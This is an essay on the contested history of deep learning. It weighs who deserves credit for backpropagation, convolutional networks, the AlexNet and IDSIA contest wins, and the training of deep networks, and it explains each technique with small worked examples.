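When Rumelhart told Hinton about backpropagation in 1982, Hinton, by his own account, "first of all explained to him why it wouldn't work". One objection was that if all the weights start out equal, the hidden units receive identical error signals and stay identical, a problem that random starting weights solve. Hinton also expected the method to get stuck in local minima. He tried it in an experiment on relearning, failed to get the effect he wanted, and went back to Boltzmann machines. Sejnowski was quicker to see its value. Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983, and he found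 it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine's learning rule.

Hinton returned to backpropagation after more than a year of trying to improve Boltzmann machines. He asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, but they all refused, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. He nearly gave up after his first test, which passed eight patterns through three hidden units. He had expected the units to settle on a binary code, and when they did not, he decided that the method was not much good. He then noticed that the network's error was zero.

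In this history, Rumelhart was the source of the idea within the group, and he was the first author of both papers. He and Hinton began writing up the work in the spring of 1985 and ran "a whole bunch of experiments" for it. The role of Ronald Williams, the third author, is less clear. He worked at Rumelhart's institute in San Diego, which lists a May 1985 technical report by him, *Feature Discovery Through Error-Correction Learning*. So he was himself working on the same problem some months before the joint report came out.

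### What the 1986 papers showed

The paper ACM named in 2019, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), came out first as a report and then as a book chapter. Its stated "main theoretical contribution" was an efficient way to compute the derivatives. Its main empirical claim was that local minima, "apparently fatal" to the method, did not matter in a wide variety of tasks. Linnainmaa and Werbos had already made the theoretical contribution, though Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did not know it, so the empirical claim was much more their own.

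A standard test was the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. No network without hidden units can solve it. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on it hundreds of times, and training got stuck only twice. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that networks with more hidden units learned faster. Those with 2 needed about 245 presentations of the patterns on average, and those with 32 needed about 120. All these networks were tiny by later standards, so the results could not show that large ones would behave as well.

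ACM instead credited Hinton with discovering that networks trained with backpropagation form their own internal representations. The best evidence is an experiment in the *Nature* letter that used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same shape. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to turn on the output units for the right people, here Colin's two aunts. There were 104 such facts, and the network trained on 100 of them for 1,500 rounds.

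The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people, so it did not indicate Colin's nationality or generation. It fed into a layer of only six hidden units. After training, Rumelhart and colleagues examined the weights into those six units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced nearly the same pattern, and the network could apply what it had learned from one tree to the other. It got all four of the remaining facts right.

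The test had only four cases, and the researchers had designed the family trees to have a hidden structure. But they had not given the network any information about generations or branches, and the experiment made it easy to see what the network had learned. In a 2018 interview that Vu-Quoc and Humer quote, Hinton said that psychologists regarded an algorithm that could learn representations as "a big breakthrough".

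The letter called backpropagation "a new learning procedure". Its four references were to Rosenblatt's book, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, LeCun's 1985 paper and the three researchers' own chapter. In the text, the three researchers also credited the rivals they knew about, Parker and LeCun, with discovering variants independently. Neither the letter nor the 1985 report cited Kelley, Linnainmaa or Werbos. In 1995, Rumelhart did not feel bad about this. He counted at least three independent discoveries and said that "maybe we should have done better scholarship", but that the group had been unaware of any precursors.

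Synced (2020) reported that Hinton, in a reply to Schmidhuber, said press accounts that he invented backpropagation were "completely wrong". He called it a rare case in which "an academic feels he has got too much credit for something". His University of Toronto website biography is worded less carefully, describing him as one of the researchers who "introduced" the algorithm.

### Is a general method enough?

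The historical facts are now fairly clear, and most of the remaining dispute is over how to describe Linnainmaa's contribution. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa with the modern, efficient version of backpropagation and Werbos with first applying it to neural networks. On this view, backpropagation is a general method, and training neural networks is one use of it.

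The mathematics supports Schmidhuber. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey, describes backpropagation as "essentially equivalent" to the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, the present name for Linnainmaa's method. A textbook that Bengio co-wrote, quoted by Vu-Quoc and Humer, also calls backpropagation a special case of a broader class of techniques. Applying Linnainmaa's method to a neural network requires no new theorem, because a network is a calculation like any other. That is presumably why Werbos's committee found his idea trivial.

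If Linnainmaa deserves the credit because his method covers neural networks in principle, then by the same reasoning it should go to Leibniz, since the chain rule covers everything Linnainmaa did. The natural reply is that the chain rule does not specify the order of multiplication, and Linnainmaa's order is what saves computation. But if that addition counts, so should the considerable work he left to others. They had to replace threshold units with smooth ones, recognize that hidden layers could be trained by computing derivatives, and find out whether gradient descent would reach good solutions, which no method for computing derivatives can guarantee.

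Several people who understood the mathematics also rejected its application to neural networks. According to Werbos, Ho knew the control-theory version as well as anyone and was still sceptical. Minsky said in a 1991 interview that Werbos's idea was "not a good discovery", because it learned slowly and could not learn anything difficult. Hinton had to be persuaded. They would not have resisted so much if the step from derivatives to neural networks had been routine.

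The dispute is also partly over two definitions of "backpropagation", though neither gives priority to Rumelhart, Hinton or LeCun. Strictly, the word means only the computation of the gradients. Linnainmaa has the best claim to have first published that in its general form, with the control engineers as close forerunners. The *Nature* letter used the word for the whole learning procedure, including the changes to the weights. Under that definition, Werbos has priority, with Amari as the main forerunner.

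### How ACM's wording compares

The family-tree experiment justifies ACM's use of the verb "demonstrated" in its entry for Hinton. Schmidhuber agreed on this point four years before the award, writing in his 2015 survey that the 1986 paper had helped to popularise the algorithm and had shown by experiment "the emergence of useful internal representations in hidden layers". The entry is less fair to Rumelhart. It credits Hinton with the demonstration and names Rumelhart as a co-author, although Rumelhart had brought the method to the group and had spent some time persuading Hinton to take it seriously.

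ACM's claim that LeCun "proposed an early version of the backpropagation algorithm" is accurate only if "early" means before 1986. His version came 11 years after Werbos's thesis and 15 after Linnainmaa's, and the press release mentions neither. ACM also praised him for "a clean derivation of it based on variational principles", but Kelley and Bryson had already used variational methods in control theory, where the algorithm originated.

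LeCun's work with Léon Bottou on systems built from trainable modules has a better claim to novelty. Each module needs two routines. The first computes the module's output from its input. The second takes the rate at which the error changes with that output and returns the rates at which the error changes with the module's input and weights. In the two-weight example, each multiplication could be a module, and the second module would receive the rate 1 and return the rate 2. Because every module follows the same convention, a programmer can connect them in almost any arrangement and train the whole system without deriving new equations. LeCun compared the modules to "Lego bricks" when he described the idea to Facebook.

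Speelpenning's 1980 program could already generate code automatically for the gradients of a differentiable calculation. Bottou and LeCun's contribution was the idea of using trainable modules as the standard parts of a learning system.

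## Who invented the networks that learned to recognise images?

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, designed the first convolutional network in 1979. Researchers in Japan trained such networks by backpropagation in 1987 and 1988. LeCun's group at Bell Labs did so in 1989 and later built a commercial product. Most specialists in image recognition adopted the method only after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a large convolutional network. By then a Swiss team that included Dan Ciresan and Schmidhuber had won four other contests with a similar design.

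### How a convolutional network works

A convolutional network detects a small pattern anywhere in an image by applying the same detector, called a filter, at every position. Suppose the image is a scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels and the filter is a grid of 5 by 5 weights. The program lays the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each of the 25 pixels by the weight above it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats the calculation. If the weights in the filter's middle column are positive and the others are negative, the sum is large wherever there is a thin vertical stroke.

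The filter fits into 24 positions across and 24 down, which gives 576 outputs, all using the same 25 weights. If each output had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need 784 × 576 = 451,584 weights. A real layer has several filters, each for a different pattern, but ten filters would need only 250 weights. With so few weights to set, the network can learn from fewer examples.

Sharing weights complicates the training only slightly. A shared weight affects the error through all 576 outputs, so backpropagation computes its effect at each position, adds up these effects, and changes the weight once.

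Most convolutional networks then downsample by replacing each block of neighbouring outputs with a single number. With blocks of 2 by 2, the 24-by-24 grid shrinks to 12 by 12. This number can be the average of the four outputs or, in max-pooling, the largest of them. For a block that contains 0.8 and three zeros, the average is 0.2 and the largest is 0.8. Neither changes if the 0.8 moves to another place in the block, so the network tolerates small shifts in the image. Later layers repeat both steps, combining strokes into corners, loops and eventually whole digits.

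In a 1989 University of Toronto technical report, LeCun measured the benefit of shared weights by training several networks on the same 320 handwritten digits and testing them on a small set of 160 others. An ordinary network with 3,214 weights got 87% right. A network with two layers of shared weights got 98.4% right with only 1,060 weights.

### Fukushima's neocognitron

Fukushima based his design on neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar at a particular angle and place, while complex cells respond to similar bars but tolerate changes in position. Fukushima's network, the neocognitron, had a layer of units modelled on each, and then, as *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) explains, it "simply repeats the process again". The simple units acted as filters, and the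 complex units downsampled by averaging. Fukushima published the design in Japanese in 1979 and in English the next year.

The neocognitron learned without labelled examples. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, explains that training changed the connections into the simple units but not those into the complex units. Units competed to respond to each image, and the winner strengthened its connections to the inputs that had activated it. Units therefore specialised in common patterns, whether or not those patterns helped to distinguish one character from another. The procedure did not use the network's mistakes to improve its filters. Fukushima added supervised learning in later versions.

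In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014, published in a journal in 2015), Schmidhuber called the neocognitron "very similar" to the networks that were then winning contests, apart from how Fukushima set the weights. That difference is large, but the layout is plainly the same. Fukushima has priority for the convolutional network as an architecture, and nobody in the dispute seriously contests it.

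### Adding backpropagation

Alex Waibel, a German researcher working in Japan, combined shared weights with backpropagation in 1987. His time-delay network recognised speech, so its filters moved along a recording instead of across an image. A consonant sounds much the same if it starts a few hundredths of a second later, just as a stroke looks the same a few pixels to the right. Waibel presented the work at a meeting in Tokyo and published a fuller journal paper in 1989 with four co-authors, including Hinton.

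The word "convolution" entered neural network research at about the same time. The December 2025 version of Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) credits it to a 1987 paper by Toshiteru Homma and colleagues, including Les Atlas.

In 1988 Wei Zhang and three colleagues, also in Japan, trained a two-dimensional convolutional network by backpropagation and applied it to letters of the English alphabet. They presented it at the annual conference of the Japan Society of Applied Physics, in a paper in Japanese with an English abstract. LeCun and six co-authors at Bell Labs published *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* the following year. According to Schmidhuber, Zhang's group also submitted the first journal article on the subject.

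Zhang's paper was so little known that Schmidhuber seems to have missed it for years. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) and again in the 2014 survey, he credited LeCun with applying backpropagation to Fukushima's kind of layer in 1989. In the 2022 version of his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, he wrote only that LeCun's team had "contributed improvements", and he still did not mention Zhang. He later put Zhang first and LeCun second. Schmidhuber specialises in finding neglected papers, so his delay suggests that Zhang's had very little influence and that LeCun could easily have been unaware of it in 1989.

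Other researchers introduced max-pooling. Kouichi Yamaguchi and colleagues used it for speech in 1990, and Juyang Weng and colleagues used it for images in 1992. Weng's group did not train its network with backpropagation. According to the 2014 survey, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues, including LeCun, first combined backpropagation with max-pooling in an image network of this type in 2007.

### Reading cheques

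LeCun's group spent the next decade turning the zip-code network into a system that banks could use. The best-known version, LeNet-5, had seven layers and appeared in a 1998 paper by LeCun, Léon Bottou, Bengio and Patrick Haffner. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) dates the start of commercial use earlier, to 1993 for cash machines and 1996 for banks.

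Recognising a single digit is only part of reading a cheque. People often write the digits of an amount so close together that the digits touch. A program that cuts the writing in the wrong place may split a 4 into two pieces, one of which looks like a 1. But a program cannot tell where one digit ends without some idea of what the digits are.

The Bell Labs system solved this by postponing the decision about where to cut. It made many possible cuts, and the convolutional network scored how well each resulting piece matched each digit. The system then compared readings of the whole amount and chose the one with the best total score. A bad cut might produce one convincing digit, but it usually left a meaningless scrap beside that digit, which lowered the total. The group could also train the parts of the system together, adjusting the weights so that the correct reading of the whole amount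 scored better than the other readings. They called this design a graph transformer network, which is unrelated to the transformers in today's language models.

Bengio contributed to this treatment of sequences. ACM stated that AT&T and NCR, a maker of bank machines, used his work on probabilistic models of sequences in their cheque reader, and he was the third author of the 1998 paper. The cheque reader was more than a convolutional network, and LeCun did not create it alone. It is hard to say how much of the system was Bengio's, since Bottou and Haffner worked on the same problem and the paper presents the result as joint work.

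### ACM's claims for LeCun

ACM wrote that LeCun "developed" convolutional networks in the 1980s. This is true if "developed" means that he extended an existing design, but most readers will take it to mean that he invented them, which is false. ACM's press release does nothing to prevent this misunderstanding, since it mentions neither Fukushima nor Waibel. The press often uses the same wording. Fortune (2025), for example, described LeCun as "best known for developing convolutional neural networks". The astronomy paper *CNN Architecture Comparison for Radio Galaxy Classification* (2021) goes further and calls LeNet-5 "the first deep CNN", even though it mentions the neocognitron.

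ACM also claimed that LeCun was "first to train" a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits. But the *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* says that in 1986 Fukushima published a video of one of his networks recognising handwritten digits. His networks learned from examples, so ACM is wrong if any kind of learning counts as training.

If ACM meant training by backpropagation, the claim is probably right, because Zhang's group worked on letters. But it is then rather narrow, since a network that can learn letters can also learn digits. ACM places LeCun's first experiments at both Toronto and Bell Labs, and he was in Toronto in 1987–88. He may have been training such networks at the same time as Zhang or earlier, though Zhang published first.

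It would be fairer to say that LeCun's group made convolutional networks work on a practical problem and showed other researchers how to do it. Strong evidence supports crediting him with both the first important working demonstration and a great deal of influence.

### Does making it work count?

Schmidhuber rejected this kind of defence in a note of 3 August 2025, *Who invented convolutional neural networks?* He traced the work from Fukushima through Waibel and Zhang to LeCun, and pointed out that everything before LeCun had appeared in Japan. He answered the argument that making the networks work was as important as inventing them by saying that success "largely depended on whether your lab was rich enough" to buy the latest computers. Computing was about 100 times more expensive in 1979 than in 1989.

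This is a good argument for giving Zhang more credit. He and LeCun published the same basic technique within about a year of each other, and Bell Labs was a far better place to get noticed. It is less convincing as a comparison between Fukushima and LeCun. Fukushima's first network lacked a way to learn from its mistakes on labelled examples, and a faster computer would not have provided one. Money was also not enough to solve the problem of touching digits. Schmidhuber also skipped from the early 1990s to his own team's work in 2011, leaving out the 2007 work by Ranzato, LeCun and their colleagues that he had credited in his survey.

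LeCun does not seem to have answered the note publicly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, sided with Schmidhuber. He argued in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun neither invented the networks nor was the first to train them by backpropagation, which fits the evidence, as does his concession that LeCun had "devised important tricks" for making them perform better.

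Marcus also accused LeCun of rarely mentioning his predecessors, which is only partly true. LeCun's 1998 paper discusses the neocognitron. The 2015 review in *Nature* that he wrote with Bengio and Hinton also discusses it, traces the roots of convolutional networks to Fukushima, and mentions time-delay networks. In 2017 LeCun showed a slide mentioning Fukushima in a debate with Marcus. Marcus is right that the review omits Zhang. He has his own quarrel with LeCun, whom he accuses in the same essay of ignoring his criticisms of language models.

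Some of Fukushima's supporters also have interests of their own. In September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI published *The Next Frontier*, which called him "the original architect" of convolutional networks, celebrated Japan's part in the history of AI, and announced that Schmidhuber was joining the company as chief scientific adviser. Its description of Fukushima is still accurate.

### The contests of 2011 and 2012

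Convolutional networks were slow to train until researchers moved them to graphics chips, which do many multiplications at once. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues did this in 2006 and made the networks four times faster. In 2011 Dan Ciresan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, reported a 60-fold speedup for deeper networks with max-pooling. Schmidhuber, who led the group, calls their network DanNet after Ciresan. Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021), an anniversary page, states that DanNet won every contest it entered in 2011 and 2012, including four in a row before AlexNet, the network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won ImageNet.

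| Date or deadline | Task | Image size in pixels | Winner | Improvement, as Schmidhuber lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2011 | Reading handwritten Chinese | Varied | IDSIA | 3.8% and 28.9% |
| 6 August 2011 | Recognising traffic signs | 48 × 48 | IDSIA | 68.0% |
| 1 March 2012 | Tracing cell membranes in brain tissue | 512 × 512 | IDSIA | 26.1% |
| 10 September 2012 | Finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue | 2048 × 2048 | IDSIA | 8.9% |
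| 30 September 2012 | Recognising 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 256 × 256 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton | 41.4% |

The traffic-sign result was the most striking of the IDSIA wins. IDSIA's program averaged the outputs of several networks and misclassified 0.56% of the signs in the final. People misclassified 1.16% on average, and a convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and LeCun misclassified 1.69%. IDSIA had only narrowly beaten Sermanet and LeCun in an online qualifying round a few months earlier, with an error rate of 1.02% against their 1.03%. The final was the better test, because teams in the qualifying round could submit repeatedly and learn about the test images from their scores.

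Schmidhuber calls this the first superhuman result in a contest on visual recognition. It was superhuman only at classifying small pictures that each contained one of 43 kinds of sign. He acknowledged at the time that the subject was "highly restricted" and that children were still much better at recognising things in general.

In the ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses to name the main object in an ordinary photograph. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that AlexNet's guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The runner-up used hand-designed features, as most computer vision specialists then did.

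AlexNet and the IDSIA networks were all deep convolutional networks with max-pooling, trained by backpropagation on graphics chips. Krizhevsky and colleagues cited two of the IDSIA group's papers and noted that their network's layout resembled the group's. AlexNet differed mainly in its size, its rectified units and its use of dropout, a way of keeping a network from memorising its training data.

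### Why ImageNet had more effect

Researchers took up convolutional networks quickly after AlexNet's win, whereas the IDSIA wins had not led to comparable uptake. The radio galaxy paper describes the networks as the "*de facto* standard" for classifying images from then on. LeCun told James Manyika of Google that they "became the rage" in 2013 and that companies were using them widely within months. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) also discusses their use in automatic emergency braking.

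One reason is that ImageNet was a harder and more general test. Success at identifying traffic signs or cell membranes could mean that neural networks suited only a few special tasks. A network that could distinguish a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs was much harder to dismiss.

The audience also mattered, because specialists in computer vision had been competing on ImageNet with their own methods since 2010 and knew how hard it was to gain even a percentage point. AlexNet beat them by almost 11 points. Krizhevsky also released his code, so other groups could build on the result straight away.

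Schmidhuber argues that most computer vision researchers already knew about DanNet by late 2011 or early 2012, and his group presented it at the field's leading conference in July 2012. If he is right, this strengthens his case for priority but also shows how much AlexNet added, because researchers who knew of the earlier victories had mostly kept their own methods until the ImageNet result changed their minds.

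More than a year before AlexNet, IDSIA was already winning contests with networks that combined convolution, max-pooling and graphics chips. It did not win ImageNet, and there is no way of knowing how its network would have done there. In his 2014 survey, Schmidhuber modestly called such networks "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense" but an advance in efficient programming, a description that would also apply to AlexNet.

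### Rectified units and dropout

ACM credited Hinton and his collaborators Krizhevsky and Sutskever with improving convolutional networks by using rectified units and dropout. Both techniques had forerunners that the AlexNet paper did not cite.

In 1969 Fukushima used the rectified unit, which turns negative sums into zero, in a network for picking out features of an image. His unit is mathematically identical to the one used in 2012. In his history, Schmidhuber also cites related work on nerve networks by Alston Householder in 1941.

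Fukushima designed the connections in his 1969 network himself, so he did not need a function that made training easier. Krizhevsky and colleagues, by contrast, chose the rectified function because it sped up gradient descent. The S-shaped functions that were common before 2012 flatten out for large inputs. At an input of 3, the hyperbolic tangent, a popular choice, has a slope of about 0.01, so hardly any of the error signal gets through. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In one of their tests, a network with rectified units reached a given error rate six times faster than the same network with hyperbolic tangents.

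Fukushima therefore has priority for the unit, but researchers discovered only much later that it helps to train deep networks. Vinod Nair and Hinton promoted rectified units in 2010, and Bengio and two colleagues did so in 2011, so AlexNet was not the first to show this benefit.

The case of dropout is less clear. For each training example, the program switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half. Because any other unit in the layer may be off, each unit has to learn something useful on its own. After training, all the units are active, and their outputs are halved to compensate.

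Stephen Hanson's "stochastic delta rule" of 1990 also added randomness to training. Each weight has an average value and a spread, both of which are adjusted by learning, and the program draws a new value each time it uses the weight. Schmidhuber describes dropout as a variant of this rule, citing a 2018 paper whose title calls dropout a special case of it. Hanson was one of the paper's two authors.

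Dropout and Hanson's method share the idea of training a slightly different network at every step, which keeps the weights from fitting the examples too exactly. Their procedures differ more than the two versions of rectified units do. Dropout removes a whole unit along with all its outgoing weights, while Hanson varied each weight separately. The amount of randomness in dropout is also fixed in advance, whereas Hanson's network learned how much to use. Hanson deserved a citation, but his 1990 paper did not give the dropout procedure.

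Schmidhuber adds that neither technique was necessary to win vision contests. The IDSIA victories prove this for the contests his group entered, but not for ImageNet. AlexNet had about 50 adjustable numbers for each of its 1.2 million training photographs, so it could easily have memorised them, a problem called overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported substantial overfitting when they trained the network without dropout.

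### Krizhevsky, Sutskever and the people behind ImageNet

The AlexNet paper was by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in that order. Hinton has joked that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, and he got the Nobel Prize. Sutskever was convinced that a large enough network would do well on ImageNet and pushed for the attempt. Krizhevsky had already written very fast code for convolutional networks. He divided AlexNet between two graphics cards because it did not fit on one, and training took five to six days. Hinton supervised them both, and his group had developed dropout and revived rectified units.

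This account is hard to reconcile with the wording of ACM's entry, in which Hinton made the improvements "with his students". The students had the plan and did most of the work specific to AlexNet. Hinton contributed two of the techniques and the research programme that made them think a large neural network was worth trying. Later accounts also tend to put Hinton first. The National Academies' profile *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) describes the builders of AlexNet as "Hinton and two of his students", though it names the students.

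Fei-Fei Li's group published the ImageNet dataset in 2009, in a paper whose first author was Jia Deng. The group gathered millions of photographs from the internet and paid many online workers to check what the pictures showed. The collections that most researchers had used before then were too small to train a network of AlexNet's size. The ImageNet contest also gave everyone the same photographs and the same secret test, so its results were hard to dispute.

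The dataset alone was not enough to produce the breakthrough. The winners of the ImageNet contests in 2010 and 2011 had access to about as many photographs, and their error rates were roughly 28% and 26%. Convolutional networks had been available for more than 20 years, but without such a large dataset. Li later shared a major prize for her part, but ACM's press release mentions the ImageNet contest without naming anyone who created it.

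## Who made networks with many layers trainable?

Several groups made networks with many layers trainable, using different methods. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, trained networks one layer at a time. Schmidhuber in 1991, and Hinton with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh in 2006, began by training each layer on unlabeled data. Most present networks use a method that goes back to Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich. In 1991 he explained why deep networks were hard to train and proposed a connection that carries the error signal back at full strength. He and Schmidhuber built LSTM around it, and in 2015 two groups used similar connections to train networks with a hundred layers or more.

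### How the error signal vanishes

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a factor at every layer it passes through. The factor is the weight of a connection times the slope of a unit's function. If every factor is 0.9, the fraction left after 100 layers is:

0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027

Less than 0.003 per cent of the signal then reaches the first layers, so their weights hardly change, and the later layers have to work with the nearly random output of those layers. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If every factor is 1.1, the signal instead grows almost 14,000-fold, and the weights change by huge, useless amounts.

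The problem is worst in recurrent networks. They process a sequence one step at a time, feeding their state from each step into the next, so backpropagation treats each step as another layer. Suppose the right answer after 100 words depends on the first word. The error signal reaches the last few words almost intact, but it has to travel back through 100 steps to reach the first. The network therefore learns to use recent words and ignores the first one.

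The units that most researchers used made this nearly unavoidable. Their S-shaped logistic function has a slope of at most 0.25, so the factor is below 1 whenever the weight is below 4, as Hochreiter (1998) pointed out in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient*. With a weight of 1, less than a millionth of the signal survives ten steps. Bigger weights do not help much, because they push units towards the flat ends of the curve. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it magnifies the influence of recent inputs as much as that of earlier ones.

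### Hochreiter's thesis and Bengio's theorem

Hochreiter (1991) first showed that the product of weights and slopes shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps. He did this in his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, which Schmidhuber supervised at the Technical University of Munich. He concluded that gradient descent could bring the product close to 1 only slowly and with great difficulty. Because training normally starts with small weights, the signal is usually too weak from the beginning.

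Bengio came to the problem by asking what a network needs to remember a single bit. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) studied one unit that feeds its output back to itself. If the feedback weight is above 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative, and can store a bit by staying in one of them. Small disturbances die away because the unit returns to its stable state. The effect of a small change in an early input dies away for the same reason, and so does the gradient, which measures that effect. With a weight of 1.25, for example, the unit settles near 0.71, where each step passes on about 0.62 of any small change, so less than 0.01 per cent remains after 20 steps.

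Bengio and his co-authors proved that this holds for a wide class of systems. A network that stores information in stable states of this kind can be robust to noise or easy to train by gradient descent, but not both. In their experiments, even the single unit rarely learned its task when the sequences were long.

The two works overlap a great deal. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, a later paper that Bengio co-wrote, locates the difficulty in a "matrix product", which is Hochreiter's product written for a whole layer. Hochreiter has priority, because his thesis came almost two years before the journal received the other manuscript in April 1993. He also noted that stable states and a constant error signal are conflicting aims, but he showed this only for one type of unit. Bengio and his co-authors proved the general theorem. They also published in English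 in a leading journal, whereas few people outside Germany are likely to have read a student's thesis in German.

### One layer at a time

Ivakhnenko and Lapa avoided the problem by never sending an error signal through more than one layer. In the usual version of their method, each unit takes just two inputs, x and y, and computes:

a + bx + cy + dx² + ey² + fxy

The program uses a standard statistical calculation to find the six coefficients that bring this formula's results as close as possible to the correct answers. It does this for many pairs of inputs, tests the resulting units on separate data and discards the poor ones. The outputs of the remaining units become the inputs for the next layer. The program stops adding layers when the results on the separate data no longer improve. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

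Ivakhnenko's method could train deep networks 15 years before the *Nature* letter on backpropagation. Its weakness is that every unit has to predict the final answer by itself. In Hinton's family-tree experiment, one hidden unit came to encode a person's generation, which helps produce the answer only in combination with other units. Ivakhnenko's program would probably have discarded such a unit. Engineers used his method for forecasting and control, but today's networks train all their layers together and derive very little from it.

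### The Boltzmann machine

Hinton and Terry Sejnowski introduced the Boltzmann machine in 1983, and with David Ackley, a student at Carnegie Mellon, they published a fuller account two years later. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and a connection has the same weight in both directions. Every pattern of units has an energy:

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j − Σ b_i s_i

Here s_i is the state of unit i, w_ij is the weight between units i and j, b_i is a bias that makes unit i more or less likely to be on, and the first sum counts each pair once. When the network runs for a long time, switching units on and off at random, it visits each pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−E), so low-energy patterns are the most common. For example, two units with a weight of 2 between them and no biases have an energy of −2 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Since e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is 1 for each of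 the other three patterns, both units are on 7.4/10.4, or 71 per cent, of the time.

Learning means adjusting the weights until the network, running freely, produces patterns as often as they occur in the data:

change in w_ij = η × (how often i and j are both on with data − how often they are both on when running freely)

If both units are on in only half of the data, the rule lowers the weight, because 0.5 − 0.71 is negative. The weight stops changing at about 1.1, where the two frequencies match. The same rule works for hidden units, which the data do not specify. No error signal travels back through layers, and each weight change uses information only from the two units that the weight connects. But measuring the frequencies is very slow, because the network has to settle into its typical behaviour before each weight change.

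Sejnowski was an equal partner in this work. He had trained as a physicist under John Hopfield, whose 1982 network had an energy function of the same form. Hopfield's network stored patterns using a simple formula and had no hidden units. Hinton and Sejnowski added random switching, hidden units and a rule for training them. ACM's word "invented" is therefore accurate for the learning machine, though not for the energy function. ACM named Sejnowski but left out Ackley.

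The Nobel committee for physics cited the Boltzmann machine in 2024, but almost no current system uses one. It influenced deep learning mainly through a simplified version, the restricted Boltzmann machine, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1986. This version has one visible and one hidden layer and no connections within a layer, so the program can update all the units in a layer at once. In 2002 Hinton found that training worked well enough even if the network ran freely for only a step or so.

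### Pre-training in 1991 and 2006

Schmidhuber's stack of recurrent networks shortens the sequence. The lowest network is trained to predict each input from the earlier ones, which needs no labels. It passes an input and its time step up to the next network only when its prediction fails. If a sequence has 101 symbols and only the first one varies, the lower network soon predicts the other 100. The upper network then receives only the first symbol, so it doesn't have to bridge a gap of 100 steps.

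Hochreiter tested the idea, which he credited to Schmidhuber, on a task with a delay of ten steps. An ordinary recurrent network needed 5,000 sequences to learn the task at the better of two step sizes, while a stack of two networks needed 200. The stack depends on predictable input. If most of the symbols are random, the lower network passes nearly everything up and the sequence stays long. Schmidhuber wrote in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* that the stack "partially overcame" the problem, which seems right.

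Hinton, Osindero and Teh built their deep belief network out of restricted Boltzmann machines. They trained one machine on images of handwritten digits, froze its weights, and used the activity of its hidden units as data for a second machine. A third machine at the top also received the labels. Finally, they adjusted all the layers together. The network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and misclassified 1.25 per cent of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. The best comparable network trained by backpropagation alone misclassified about 1.5 per cent. A support vector machine, then a more fashionable method, misclassified 1.4 per cent.

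This was a small improvement, and convolutional networks were already doing better, with errors below 1 per cent. Their design had the advantage of taking account of which pixels are neighbours, whereas the deep belief network would have done just as well with the pixels in scrambled order. The paper mattered mainly because it persuaded people that deep networks could be trained. Bengio's and LeCun's groups soon published their own ways of pre-training layers. Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl applied the method to speech recognition from 2009, and within three years Microsoft, IBM and Google had adopted networks of this kind for the same task.

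Schmidhuber pre-trained a deep stack of networks without labels and then used it for a labelled task 15 years before Hinton's group did. Fukushima had trained the layers of the neocognitron without labels even earlier, but not as preparation for supervised training. Hinton's 2006 algorithm was still new, because Schmidhuber's networks predict the next item in a sequence and shorten the sequence, while restricted Boltzmann machines model the patterns in a single image. There is little sign that Hinton's group derived its method from Schmidhuber's, and the wave of research after 2006 clearly started from Hinton's.

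### The result of 2010

In 2010 Dan Ciresan, Ueli Meier, Luca Gambardella and Schmidhuber showed that pre-training was unnecessary for the same digits. They used backpropagation on a graphics chip to train an ordinary network with five hidden layers, without convolution or unlabelled data. It misread only 0.35 per cent of the test digits. They had repeatedly made slight distortions to the training images, which gave the network an effectively unlimited supply of examples. The deep belief network was trained without such distortions, so comparing the two error rates does not measure the value of pre-training. But the result showed that plain backpropagation could train a network of that depth, given enough examples and computing power.

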